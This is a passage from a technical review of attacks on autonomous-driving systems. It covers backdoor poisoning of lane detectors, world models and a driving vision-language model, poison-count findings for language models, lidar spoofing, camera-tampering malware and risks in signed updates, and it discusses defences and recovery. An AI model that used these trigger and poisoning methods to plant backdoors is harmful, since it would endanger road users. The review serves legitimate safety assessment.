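Lane detection has a more direct effect on steering. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one on its side, placed in the next lane near the boundary. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers could not find this arrangement in common driving datasets. They altered 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images by inserting the cones and redrawing the labelled lane boundary to lead into the neighbouring lane.

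The researchers measured error as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lanes. With 20 altered pictures in the training data, or 0.55% of the total, the four models tested were off by 15.8 to 24.6 degrees on average when the cones were present. Clean models were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same pictures. Without the cones, the backdoored models did about as well as the clean ones. A car that followed a 20-degree error for 5 metres would move about 1.7 metres sideways, which is enough to cross the line in most lanes.

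Anyone who looked at those labels could see they were wrong, so Han and colleagues also built a version harder to spot. Training software usually shrinks pictures before the model receives them. The researchers adjusted the pixels so that the full-size picture looked normal and matched its label, while the shrunken one showed a different road with the cones in it. Models trained on these pictures were off by 21.3 to 34.9 degrees when the cones were present.

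The team then put backdoored models in two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The small vehicle turned left where the road turned right and hit roadside trees. So a whole vehicle did fail, but the paper gives no success rate for these demonstrations.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did count runs in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, though with a much smaller vehicle. They used mud as the trigger, training the model to respond to patches of brown pixels of any shape in any position, so that dirt on the road or on the camera lens could activate the backdoor. They then drove a small robot car along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h, 20 times in each of nine conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot left its lane.

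| Condition | Camera level | Camera tilted down | Bright light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mud stickers on the road | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Dirt on up to 10% of the lens | 85% | 85% | 75% |

The effect is large, but the experiment didn't test an unpoisoned model with the same mud, so some of the lane departures might have happened without the backdoor, particularly those with a dirty lens. The robot also used a simple program that kept it between the detected lines, whereas a production car may have other checks for bad lane estimates.

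Their results on pictures also need careful interpretation. The success rate is the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen position. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it was between 66.8% and 88.2%, depending on the model. But weaker attacks levelled off at about 53% on all four models, which suggests that the success rate can be about 53% even when the attack has no effect.

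### Models that predict or describe the road

Some newer driving systems contain a video world model, which takes recent camera frames and predicts what will happen next. Another model then plans a path from the prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned such a system with eight-frame clips. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of each clip and left the last four unchanged. From enough of these clips, the world model learns that such riders disappear.

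With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from the predicted future in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, the rider was missing and the planner also kept going when it should have yielded. The clean system was already unsafe, with equivalent figures of 18.8% and 12.5%. Shuai and colleagues had trained the planner only on clean data, so checking that data would not have revealed the problem. The error came from the model that supplied the planner's input.

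The researchers tested the models on recorded clips. No car drove, even in simulation, so the system never received the new frames a real car would get as the rider came closer. They also tested only one driving system, which used a front camera, and only one trigger design.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked DriveVLM, a vision-language model for driving. Their backdoor activates only when graffiti on a wall is combined with an instruction in a different language from the usual one, such as Chinese instead of English. On the larger version of the model, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average with 2.5% to 10% of the data poisoned, and it never activated by mistake. These rates are for the model's answers, not a vehicle's movements. If the car's software always prompts the model in English, graffiti alone can't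 activate the backdoor.

In both of these 2026 experiments, the poisoned models scored better than the clean ones on some ordinary tests, so a good score is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

A trigger can also be a movement rather than an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), other vehicles activate the backdoor by driving along particular trajectories. The attack targeted five end-to-end driving agents that had learned from recorded experience.

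### Access and dataset size

How much a carmaker should worry about poisoning depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker to reach the training data. In the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, only three of the 21 studies that traced an attack to a vehicle failure gave the attacker access at training time, and the reviewers consider such access hard to get in practice. That seems right for a stranger but less so for an employee of a labelling company, who handles thousands of pictures and would need to alter perhaps 20.

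None of the studies described here reports a confirmed poisoning of a production vehicle. Researchers planted every backdoor in this section. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor causes no failures until something triggers it, and outsiders can't inspect carmakers' training data.

Evidence from language models suggests that a large dataset does not dilute the poison enough to prevent an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch, the largest on about 43 times as much text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly the same, so the share of poisoned data needed fell as the dataset grew.

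They did not test vehicles, and text differs from camera images in many ways. The lane and world-model experiments above varied the share of poisoned data but not the size of the dataset, so they can't show whether the same thing happens in driving. Until someone tests this, a carmaker shouldn't treat the size of its dataset as a defence, or assume that an attack that used 5% of a small research dataset would need 5% of a much larger one.

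### What decides the safety consequence

A carmaker that suspects it has trained a model on poisoned data needs to know which driving functions, if any, use the model. Twenty bad lane labels might affect the car's steering, but poisoned data in a voice assistant that picks music can't. More than one function may be affected, because several can share the same training data or underlying model.

It also matters how often the trigger occurs on real roads. An attacker can place two cones beside a road on purpose, but a lorry that clips one can leave them in the same arrangement. Any estimate of exposure for a backdoor therefore has to include chance triggers as well as deliberate ones.

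The next question is whether another sensor or check would catch the error. In the *BadDreamer* example, a separate emergency-braking system with radar might still detect the rider and stop the car. A second camera would help much less if its model had been trained on the same poisoned clips, because both models would fail together. Redundancy protects against poisoning only if the backup was trained on different data or wasn't trained on data at all.

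Tracking objects over time protected the simulated cars from most stickers, but it may also be weaker against backdoors. The tracker in those simulations deleted a sign after six missed frames. If a backdoor hides an object in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the object in all of any given six frames is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An attacker who controls the training data can also include the trigger at many distances and angles, as Zhang and colleagues did with mud, so that the trigger keeps working as the car approaches.

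Finally, the carmaker needs to know how many vehicles run the model. If the model is poisoned, the same trigger works on all of them, whereas stickers on a stop sign affect only the cars that pass that sign. A software update could deliver the poisoned model to all of those vehicles overnight.

### A mud trigger with no attacker

Chance triggers can add up across many cars. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a carmaker has 200,000 cars that stay in lane using a poisoned lane-detection model like the one in the mud experiment. Each car makes two trips a day with lane keeping on, for a total of 400,000 trips. On one trip in 2,000, mud on the road or dirt on the lens matches the trigger well enough to shift the detected lanes, so this happens 200 times a day. If drivers correct 99 out of 100 of these shifts in time, two cars a day still leave their lane.

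The backdoor could injure someone in the oncoming lane even if the attacker lost interest years ago, never meant to hurt anyone, or planned to use it on only one particular car. Activations would also cluster, since a wet week during harvest puts mud on many roads at once.

A rarer trigger reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the fallen-cone arrangement occurred by chance on one trip in 10 million, the same fleet would meet it about once every 25 days. With the same drivers, an uncorrected lane departure would happen about once every seven years.

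Attack feasibility is a poor guide to urgency in a case like this. It helps estimate how likely someone is to poison the data, but once cars are running the poisoned model, the difficult part of the attack is over, and the remaining risk depends on how often cars encounter mud.

Objects that resemble the trigger can also set off a backdoor. The *BadDreamer* backdoor was meant to respond to a rider with a yellow helmet, but a yellow bicycle produced the full failure in 31.4% of tests and a rider in blue did so in 24.6%. Some of those failures may be ordinary errors, since the clean system failed in 12.5% of tests with the intended rider. Other published triggers are also common sights, such as the reflections in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

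A common trigger is at least easier to find. Zhang and colleagues activated their backdoor with pictures of mud that the model had never seen in training, so a carmaker that tests with dirty lenses and muddy roads has a good chance of noticing such a backdoor. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will prefer a rarer trigger, which is also less likely to hurt people by accident.

### Tracing the data and retraining

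Suppose the carmaker learns that someone at a labelling company altered some of its lane labels. It has to find the altered examples, so it needs records of where each picture came from, who labelled it and which versions of the dataset included it. Because of the shrinking trick described above, reviewers should look at each picture at the size the model receives. If they can't tell which examples are bad, the carmaker can discard everything from that source and accept having less data.

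It then has to find every model that learned from those examples, directly or indirectly. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored detector for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the old trigger. For a model retrained from a clean detector, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. So a team that downloads or inherits a poisoned model can get part of the backdoor without using the poisoned data. The search should also cover models that depend on a poisoned model's output, like the planner in *BadDreamer*, and models trained on labels that a poisoned model produced.

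Deleting the poisoned examples does not repair a model that has already learned from them. Continuing to train the model on clean data takes much less computation than starting again, but it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger, which doesn't appear in that data. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, 50 more passes through clean data lowered their attack's success rate by only 7.41%.

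Han and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of a network and then trains the rest a little more. Removing a few parts left the backdoor working, but removing many also ruined lane detection on ordinary pictures. It is safer to retrain from a starting point that predates the poisoned data. Retraining from an earlier starting point is also safer if an attacker altered the model file directly, though the training data may then be fine.

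If the carmaker knows the trigger, it can test the retrained model on the same scenes with and without it, and compare the results with those of a model that was never poisoned. This comparison is needed because even an unpoisoned model usually fails some tests. In *BadDreamer*, the clean system failed one test in eight. The tests should include near matches to the trigger, and should run in the whole vehicle if the original problem appeared there.

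If the trigger is unknown, no practical test can prove that the backdoor is gone, because nobody can try every object in every position. Some tools search for hidden triggers, but Han and colleagues point out that well-known ones only work on models that sort pictures into classes, whereas a lane detector outputs positions. The carmaker then has to rely mainly on its records of which data went into the new model for assurance. The new model will also make some errors that the old one didn't, so it needs the full set of safety tests as well as the test for the backdoor.

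## What changes when an attacker tampers with sensors, models or updates?

Stickers reach a driving system through its camera, and poisoned images through its training data, just as ordinary inputs do. Tampering with sensors, models or updates interferes with the system more directly. What the attacker alters affects what access they need and how many vehicles they can reach.

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Vehicles affected |
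|---|---|---|
| Signals entering a sensor | Suitable equipment aimed at the car, from the roadside or another vehicle | Usually one at a time |
| Data inside the vehicle | A device on a sensor's cable, or malicious software on the car's computer | Each vehicle on which the attacker installs it |
| Model files or updates | The carmaker's or a supplier's systems for building and signing software | Every vehicle that installs the update |

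Someone with access to a single car might also replace its model file, but that would affect only that car.

### False lidar signals

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. A reflection that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface about 15 metres away. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can send extra pulses, which the lidar records as surfaces that aren't there. As *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains, this requires neither contact with the sensor nor tampering with the digital data after it leaves the sensor. Encrypting the sensor's cable would not help, because the measurement is already false when it enters the cable.

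Most early research tested a single lidar model from 2016, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars, six of them newer designs. They could inject more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees of the VLP-16's view. Faking a convincing car just ahead takes only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

To create false points in the shape of a car, though, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire next. Many newer lidars vary their firing times at random, mainly so that neighbouring lidars don't interfere with each other. If the attacker's prediction is off by 100 nanoseconds, the false point lands 15 metres from where the attacker intended.

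Sato and colleagues applied these measurements to simulated scenes with a fake car up to 14 metres ahead. With the VLP-16, five detector designs reported the fake car in 80% to 100% of cases. With the random timing of five newer lidars, each design's average fell to between 16% and 34%. But the benefit depended on the training data. One design still reported the fake car in every case when trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, compared with 10% when trained on Baidu Apollo data. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten points.

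On newer lidars, hiding a real object is easier than faking one because the attacker doesn't have to arrange false points into a shape. Sato and colleagues fired pulses faster than the lidar's own rate, so that a false pulse could interfere with every measurement. If the attacker fires f pulses per second and c is the speed of light, each affected point moves to a random distance between 0 and c/(2f). At a million pulses per second, the maximum is 150 metres.

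Attacks that hide objects succeeded 35% less often on average on the Helios, a newer lidar with random timing, than on the VLP-16. They succeeded 63% less often on the XT32, which marks its pulses with a distinctive pattern. The marking reduced successful attacks that insert fake objects by only 3%, because about 100 false points still got through by chance, which is often enough to fake a car but rarely enough to hide one.

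In a test on real vehicles, the attack hid five cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. At ten lidar scans a second, a tracker that deletes an object after six missed frames would lose those cars in under a second. This makes the attack more worrying than most of the sign stickers, which hid the sign too intermittently to defeat the tracker. But the test measured only detection, not what a moving car would have done.

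Researchers are still working on a defence against lidar jamming. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the points from a jammed lidar as nearly random noise. It reports that earlier mitigations do not prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian, and tries to recover the scene from the raw light signal instead of the points.

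Driverless cars can also use lidar to find their position on a stored map. In experiments on real ground vehicles, the attack in *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. Such errors weaken one protection against hidden signs, because a map showing the stop sign helps only if the car knows where it is on the map.

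Some attacks on lidar don't need a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors, although it tested real vehicles only at low speeds and in clear, dry weather.

### Altered camera data at a chosen moment

An attacker who gets inside a car's systems can change sensor data before it reaches the driving software. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents RoboTack, a program that changes pixels in camera images so that the software misjudges where a pedestrian or another car is going.

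The researchers tested RoboTack on Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL simulator. The simulated car had two cameras and a lidar, and usually travelled at 45 km/h. In one scenario it followed a slower car, and in another a pedestrian crossed the road illegally in front of it. RoboTack made the obstacle either disappear or appear to move out of the car's lane. The researchers then repeated the attacks with a random start and duration. The table shows the share of runs they counted as accidents.

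| Obstacle and false impression | RoboTack's timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian disappears | 82.6% (119 of 144) | 10.4% |
| Pedestrian moves out of lane | 84.1% (116 of 138) | 3.5% |
| Car disappears | 31.7% (32 of 101) | 4.4% |
| Car moves out of lane | 17.3% (32 of 185) | 2.8% |

Jha and colleagues summarise the results as success rates of 84.1% against pedestrians and 31.7% against vehicles, but each figure is the higher of two results. Pooling the runs gives 83.3% for pedestrians and 22.4% for vehicles.

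These "accidents" did not have to involve contact either. The simulator stopped when objects came within 4 metres of each other, so the researchers instead counted an accident whenever the car's safety margin fell below 4 metres. The safety margin is the distance the car can travel without a collision minus the distance it needs to stop, so a car that could have stopped with 3 metres to spare would count.

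Two other scenarios tested false alarms. RoboTack made a parked car or a pedestrian in the parking lane appear to move into the self-driving car's path. The self-driving car braked hard in 94.6% of runs with the parked car and 78.5% of runs with the pedestrian. The last scenario, with random traffic, was a baseline in which all details of the attack, including the target, were chosen at random. None of its 131 runs ended in an accident, but the traffic differed from that in the other scenarios, so the random-timing column above is a fairer comparison.

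RoboTack times its attack using a small neural network trained on simulations of the same driving system. The network takes the current safety margin and the obstacle's relative speed and acceleration, and predicts the margin after a given number of altered frames. RoboTack then looks for the smallest number of frames that would make the situation dangerous, and starts only if the attack would be short enough to resemble ordinary detection errors. Making a pedestrian disappear took a median of 14 frames (just under a second of video), and making a car disappear took 48 (3.2 seconds).

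Such small changes can have a large effect because Apollo's tracker uses a Kalman filter, which assumes that detection errors average out to zero. The filter combines a prediction of an object's position with each new detection. If the errors are independent, averaging n of them shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n. But RoboTack shifts the detections in one direction, by no more than the normal spread of the errors, and averaging does not remove a consistent shift.

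The experiment is much better evidence of the consequences of such an attack than of its likelihood. The attacker needs the driving system's source code, the live camera feed and a way to install the program. Jha and colleagues write that they "intentionally and explicitly skirt the problem of defining the threat model". They cite an earlier demonstration in which security researchers altered the pictures from an automotive camera that sent them unencrypted and unsigned. But in their own tests they inserted the errors into the simulation and did not break into a car.

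### Why rare situations stop being rare

It makes sense to worry less about a random fault if it can hurt someone only in a rare situation. Suppose a one-second error is dangerous only when a pedestrian is stepping out in front of the car, which happens in one of every 10,000 seconds of driving. A random one-second fault then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at a dangerous time.

A car that drives for an hour (3,600 seconds) a day will be in that situation about once every three days. Malicious software on the car can run harmlessly until then, so once an attacker has installed it, the error is almost certain to coincide with the dangerous situation within a few weeks.

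If an attacker can choose when to act, exposure matters less than how long they would have to wait for the right situation, or whether they could create it themselves. Rarity may still protect people if the situation occurs once in a car's lifetime, but not if it occurs every week.

Other attacks can use timing in the same way. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes replay attacks, in which the attacker records a car's lidar data and feeds it back later. If the attacker replays a recording of an empty road just as the car in front brakes, the data will look realistic because it came from a real scan. *SoK* (2025), a review of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, describes an attack on satellite positioning that exploits the moments when the false signal can override more reliable sensors.

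### When a second sensor protects

RoboTack altered only the camera images. The lidar protected other cars better than it protected pedestrians, because it could detect a car at distances where it could not detect a pedestrian. Apollo also took longer to register a pedestrian that only the camera detected. A car with two sensors may therefore have only one that can detect a particular object at the distance where the car needs to brake.

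Few researchers have tested attacks against fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, but researchers had evaluated only four of them with fusion. Most published success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a car with several kinds of sensor.

The protection also depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker controls everything the lidar detects, while the camera works normally. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker can't hide a pedestrian but can make the car brake for nothing. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents this false braking but lets the attacker hide a pedestrian. Real fusion software weighs the evidence in more complicated ways, but the trade-off remains.

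Both sensors can also fail together. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an object designed to fool a camera and a lidar at the same time, and another attack that alters only the lidar data but places the false points where they dominate the fused result. An attacker can also interfere after the sensors collect their data. Curran and colleagues report that malicious code in the firmware, the low-level software of a car's computer, can cause emergency braking or collisions in Apollo 7.0 even when Apollo combines camera and lidar data. A second sensor adds little protection if both data streams pass through the same compromised computer.

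Even if the sensors don't share a computer, an attacker can target one when another is already weak, for example by jamming the lidar at night, when the camera works less well. Radar is a useful third sensor because it works in the dark and often supports automatic emergency braking. Attackers can also spoof radar, although hiding an object from it takes a strong signal at short range.

Before a safety team treats a second sensor as protection, it should test whether that sensor alone can detect the relevant object early enough for the system to stop. It should also check which computers, training data and software the two sensors share.

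### Plausibility checks between sensors

A plausibility check compares measurements that ought to agree. For example, if a car's lidar suddenly places it 4 metres to the left but its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, recorded no sideways movement, the lidar's position is probably wrong. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack on lidar localisation that works in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed. The paper reports that a check against the inertial sensors detected the attack and reduced the resulting position error.

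Inertial sensors accumulate errors over time, so a check that compares them with the reported position has to allow some disagreement. An attacker who shifts the reported position slowly may be able to stay within that allowance.

Another option is to compare measurements between cars. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses lidar scans from neighbouring vehicles, since an attacker can typically spoof only one vehicle at a time. This works only when other suitable cars are nearby and their messages are trustworthy. It would not help much if all the cars had installed the same malicious update.

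RoboTack shows why small errors are hard to catch. Detectors miss objects for several frames in a row even without an attack, and Jha and colleagues kept their attack within the 99th percentile of those natural gaps. An alarm sensitive enough to catch every such attack would also go off for at least one natural gap in a hundred, which could mean many false alarms over a day of driving.

The car also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Jamming may be easy to detect because it fills the lidar's view with noise, but detection doesn't restore the view. If the car stops in its lane whenever it detects jamming, anyone with the right laser could stop it on a motorway. Slowing down and pulling over using the remaining sensors is safer, provided those sensors are good enough.

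### Model files and signed updates

An attacker who can replace a model's weight file can install a backdoor without poisoning any training data, or make the model worse at detecting pedestrians. The change needn't look suspicious, because an engineer can't tell what the model will do by reading its millions of weights.

Jha and colleagues mention the over-the-air update system and the supply chain as possible ways into a car, but tested neither. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues limited their taxonomy to attacks that manipulate the vehicle's environment, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded network attacks on connected vehicles. The small number of fleet-wide attacks in these reviews is therefore not evidence that such attacks are unlikely. The remote hack that led to the 2015 Jeep recall did not target a machine learning model, but it showed that one weakness in connected cars can affect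 a whole fleet.

The usual defence is to sign updates. The carmaker runs the update through a hash function, which produces a short digest that changes if anyone alters the file. The carmaker then signs the digest with a private key that only it should have. Each car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The car computes the digest of the file it receives and rejects the update if the signature doesn't match.

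This stops an attacker from altering an update between the carmaker and the car, but leaves several other routes open:

- An attacker can change the model before the carmaker signs it, for example by breaking into a supplier or bribing an employee. The car will then accept the malicious model as genuine.
- Someone who steals the private key, or gains control of the signing system, can sign anything.
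- The signature might cover the program but not a separate file of weights that the program loads.
- An old update still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall a version with a known flaw unless the car also checks version numbers.
- If the car checks the file only during installation, someone can replace it afterwards. Checking it again at every start makes this harder.

A carmaker can close part of the first gap by recording the model's digest when safety testing begins and comparing it with the digest of the file it ships. If they differ, someone has changed the model since testing began. But if the backdoor was already there when testing began, the digests will match, and the carmaker has to rely on its training records, as it does with poisoned data.

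Signed updates also do nothing about false signals. A perfectly genuine model will still receive false points from a jammed lidar.

### One car or a whole fleet

It may be easier to attack one car with a laser than to compromise a carmaker's update system. The attacker needs to have the right equipment and aim it at the car, but doesn't need an accomplice at the company or a stolen signing key. They also have to be near the road, which limits how many people they can hurt and narrows the area police have to search.

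An attack on a whole fleet may be rarer than attacks on single cars and still cause as much harm on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers target 20 cars a year with lasers and each attempt has a 10% chance of injuring someone. That averages two injuries a year. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone sends a malicious update to a fleet of 200,000 cars, and that 1% of those cars injure one person each before the carmaker stops them. That also averages two injuries a year, but a single attack would injure 2,000 people.

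A safety team shouldn't treat these risks as equal just because the averages match. Hospitals can treat two injured people over a year far more easily than 2,000 in a day. The probability of the fleet attack is also a guess, since there may be no past cases to estimate it from, and a tenfold error in the guess changes the average tenfold.

How many people an attack puts at risk depends more on how the attacker gets in than on what they alter. RoboTack threatens one car if it runs on a device attached to that car's camera cable, but if it is hidden in a software update, it could threaten every car that installs the update. A team that receives a report of altered camera data should therefore ask how someone could install the attack before deciding how many people are at risk.

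Releasing updates in stages can limit the damage. If a carmaker sends a new model to 1% of its cars and waits a week, it may notice a sudden increase in hard braking before the other 99% install the update. This helps less if the attacker sets the malicious behaviour to begin later, when the whole fleet has the model.

Tampering also makes recovery harder. A carmaker would normally fix a bad model by sending another update, but if an attacker controls the signing key or the update servers, the cars can't distinguish the repair from another attack. Before the cars leave the factory, the carmaker has to build in a separate way to stop affected cars from driving themselves, and a way to replace the key that doesn't depend on the stolen one.

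## Does a human driver make a flaw less serious?

Carmakers often respond to reports of flaws in driver-assistance systems by pointing out that a human is supervising. They argue that a flaw is minor because the driver can steer or brake if it causes the car to make a mistake. This argument relies on the driver to prevent unsafe vehicle behaviour from causing an injury.

That works only if the driver notices the error, still has time to correct it, and picks the right correction. A simple condition captures the timing. Suppose the error begins at time zero. The driver notices it after N seconds and needs another A seconds to act, and the last moment at which acting would prevent a crash comes after C seconds. The driver can help only if

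N + A < C

C depends mostly on the flaw and can range from under a second to forever. N depends on the driver and on whether the flaw produces anything the driver can notice. So "the driver can take over" may be a good answer to one report and a bad answer to another about the same car.

### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) has an example of each. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed.

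In one test, the team placed a television in front of the car and displayed a pattern that made a neural network detect rain, which started the wipers on a dry windscreen. Tesla replied that this was neither a safety nor a security issue, partly because customers can set the wipers by hand. That seems right, because a driver notices the wipers immediately, can take as long as they like to respond, and only needs to turn them off.

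The other tests concerned lanes. Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. It succeeded by putting patches around the line, but judged that a driver would notice even the smallest version that worked. It concluded that the lane detector was robust against this kind of attack, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

So the team tried the reverse and added a fake lane. It stuck a few small markings on the ground in a junction that had no painted lines for the car to follow. The car took them for a continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

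Tesla called this "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and "should be prepared to do so at all times". Nobody disputes that drivers can override Autopilot, but Tesla's reply contains no evidence about whether they actually stay prepared to, or how long they would have to react.

The two lane tests also differ in what a driver would see. A driver might notice large patches around a lane line and take the wheel before anything happened. A few small stickers are easy to overlook, so the driver's first sign of trouble is probably the car turning the wrong way, which leaves less time to react. The sticker test was a demonstration at one junction, and it did not measure a success rate or test how ordinary drivers respond.

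### A 35 mph sign read as 85

The supervising driver is a better defence in the next case. For *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph speed limit sign. They started with four stickers and reduced the alteration to a strip of black tape about 2 inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, made by the supplier Mobileye, read the sign as 85.

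The cars' cruise control could adopt the detected limit as its target speed, so the car began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by that much, but McAfee wrote that its testers braked well before the car reached 85 miles per hour. The acceleration seemed to happen only when the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, so the driver was probably paying some attention.

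A car that accelerates at an assumed 2 metres per second every second takes about 11 seconds to go from 35 to 85 mph. A driver who responds after 2.5 seconds will be doing 46 mph by then. This still adds some risk, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and the car now needs about three quarters more road to stop. But the driver can feel the acceleration, the remedy is obvious, and on most roads the driver has several seconds to apply it. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reported that McAfee itself did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists.

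MIT Technology Review reported that a Mobileye spokesperson suggested the altered sign would fool a human too, and that the company did not regard tricking the camera as an attack. This reply helps the carmaker less than it may seem to, because a human who would also read 85 is a poor check on the camera's reading. The protection here comes from drivers knowing roughly how fast they should be going on a given road, whatever a sign says.

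The spokesperson also said that autonomous vehicles would combine the camera with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. That is a sound design principle, but it applies to future vehicles, not the 2016 cars. Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix that generation of hardware. McAfee briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera and could not reproduce the error.

### Projected people and signs

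Cars can also react to images of things that aren't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used projectors and screens to show pictures of people and road signs to a Tesla Model X and to the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that only warns the driver.

The Mobileye device is a useful baseline because it can't move the car. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that a sign projected from a drone made the device issue a false notification. The notification can mislead or annoy a driver, but it affects the car's movement only if the driver acts on it.

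With its cruise control set to 18 mph, the Tesla detected a pedestrian projected onto the road and braked to 14 mph without the driver's input. *Demo* (2021), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes another test, in which a 42-inch television stood in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement into which the researchers had inserted a stop sign for half a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The car had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure depth, but still treated the flat image as real.

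Nassi and colleagues think the car probably slowed for a picture of a pedestrian because of a "better safe than sorry" policy. The policy is easy to defend, since slowing by 4 mph for a picture is surely better than ignoring a possible pedestrian because only one sensor detects her. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, argued that the car had mostly responded reasonably.

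According to the researchers, as reported in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, both companies avoided the question of harm in their replies. Mobileye said its system had seen an image of a street sign and that this was good enough. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration. That was a fair objection to one early test, for which they had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. It did not apply to the test in which the car braked for a projected pedestrian or the one in which projected lane lines steered it towards oncoming traffic, and the researchers said their changes had not influenced either.

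The argument that a human driver can take over is harder to make when the car brakes needlessly. To correct the error, the driver has to press the accelerator while the car is braking for what it has classified as a person. A driver who has learned that the car sometimes detects things first may reasonably wait to see what it has found. Also, the person most at risk may be in the car behind, whose driver can't override the first car and has to respond to its braking without knowing that it is needless.

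### Lane departure against reaction time

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed and tested an attack on automated lane centring, the function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They counted the attack as successful only if it worked faster than a driver could react.

The attack uses a patch on the road that looks like a dirty repair. Grey and white stains on it make the lane detector report that the lane bends. At 45 mph, one bad camera frame shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. The researchers therefore had to calculate a pattern that would keep working as the car drifted and its view of the patch changed.

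The attack targeted OpenPilot, which owners can install in many ordinary cars. The researchers took 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives and, for each clip, simulated one attack that steered the car left and one that steered it right. With the default settings, all 80 attacks succeeded, in 0.89 seconds on average. An attack succeeded if the side of the car reached the lane line, which took a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road.

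The study used a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, from a California handbook for commercial drivers that allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. Some British guidance uses 3 seconds, so the study chose the figure less favourable to its own attack.

At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 metres every second. Once the patch begins to steer it, the car reaches the lane line after 0.89 seconds and 26 metres. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react begins to correct the steering after 73 metres, so the car travels 47 metres over the line before anyone acts.

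How far the car drifts before the driver acts depends on how it moves in the meantime. If it keeps moving sideways at its average sideways speed up to that point, it will be about 2.1 metres off course, with more than half its width in the next lane. If it keeps accelerating sideways at a constant rate, it will be 5.8 metres off course, more than a whole lane. The second figure is probably too high, because the lane detector may find the real lines again once the car has passed the patch. The patches were 24 to 36 metres long and began 7 metres ahead of the car, so at 65 mph the car passes the end of the longest one after about 1.5 seconds.

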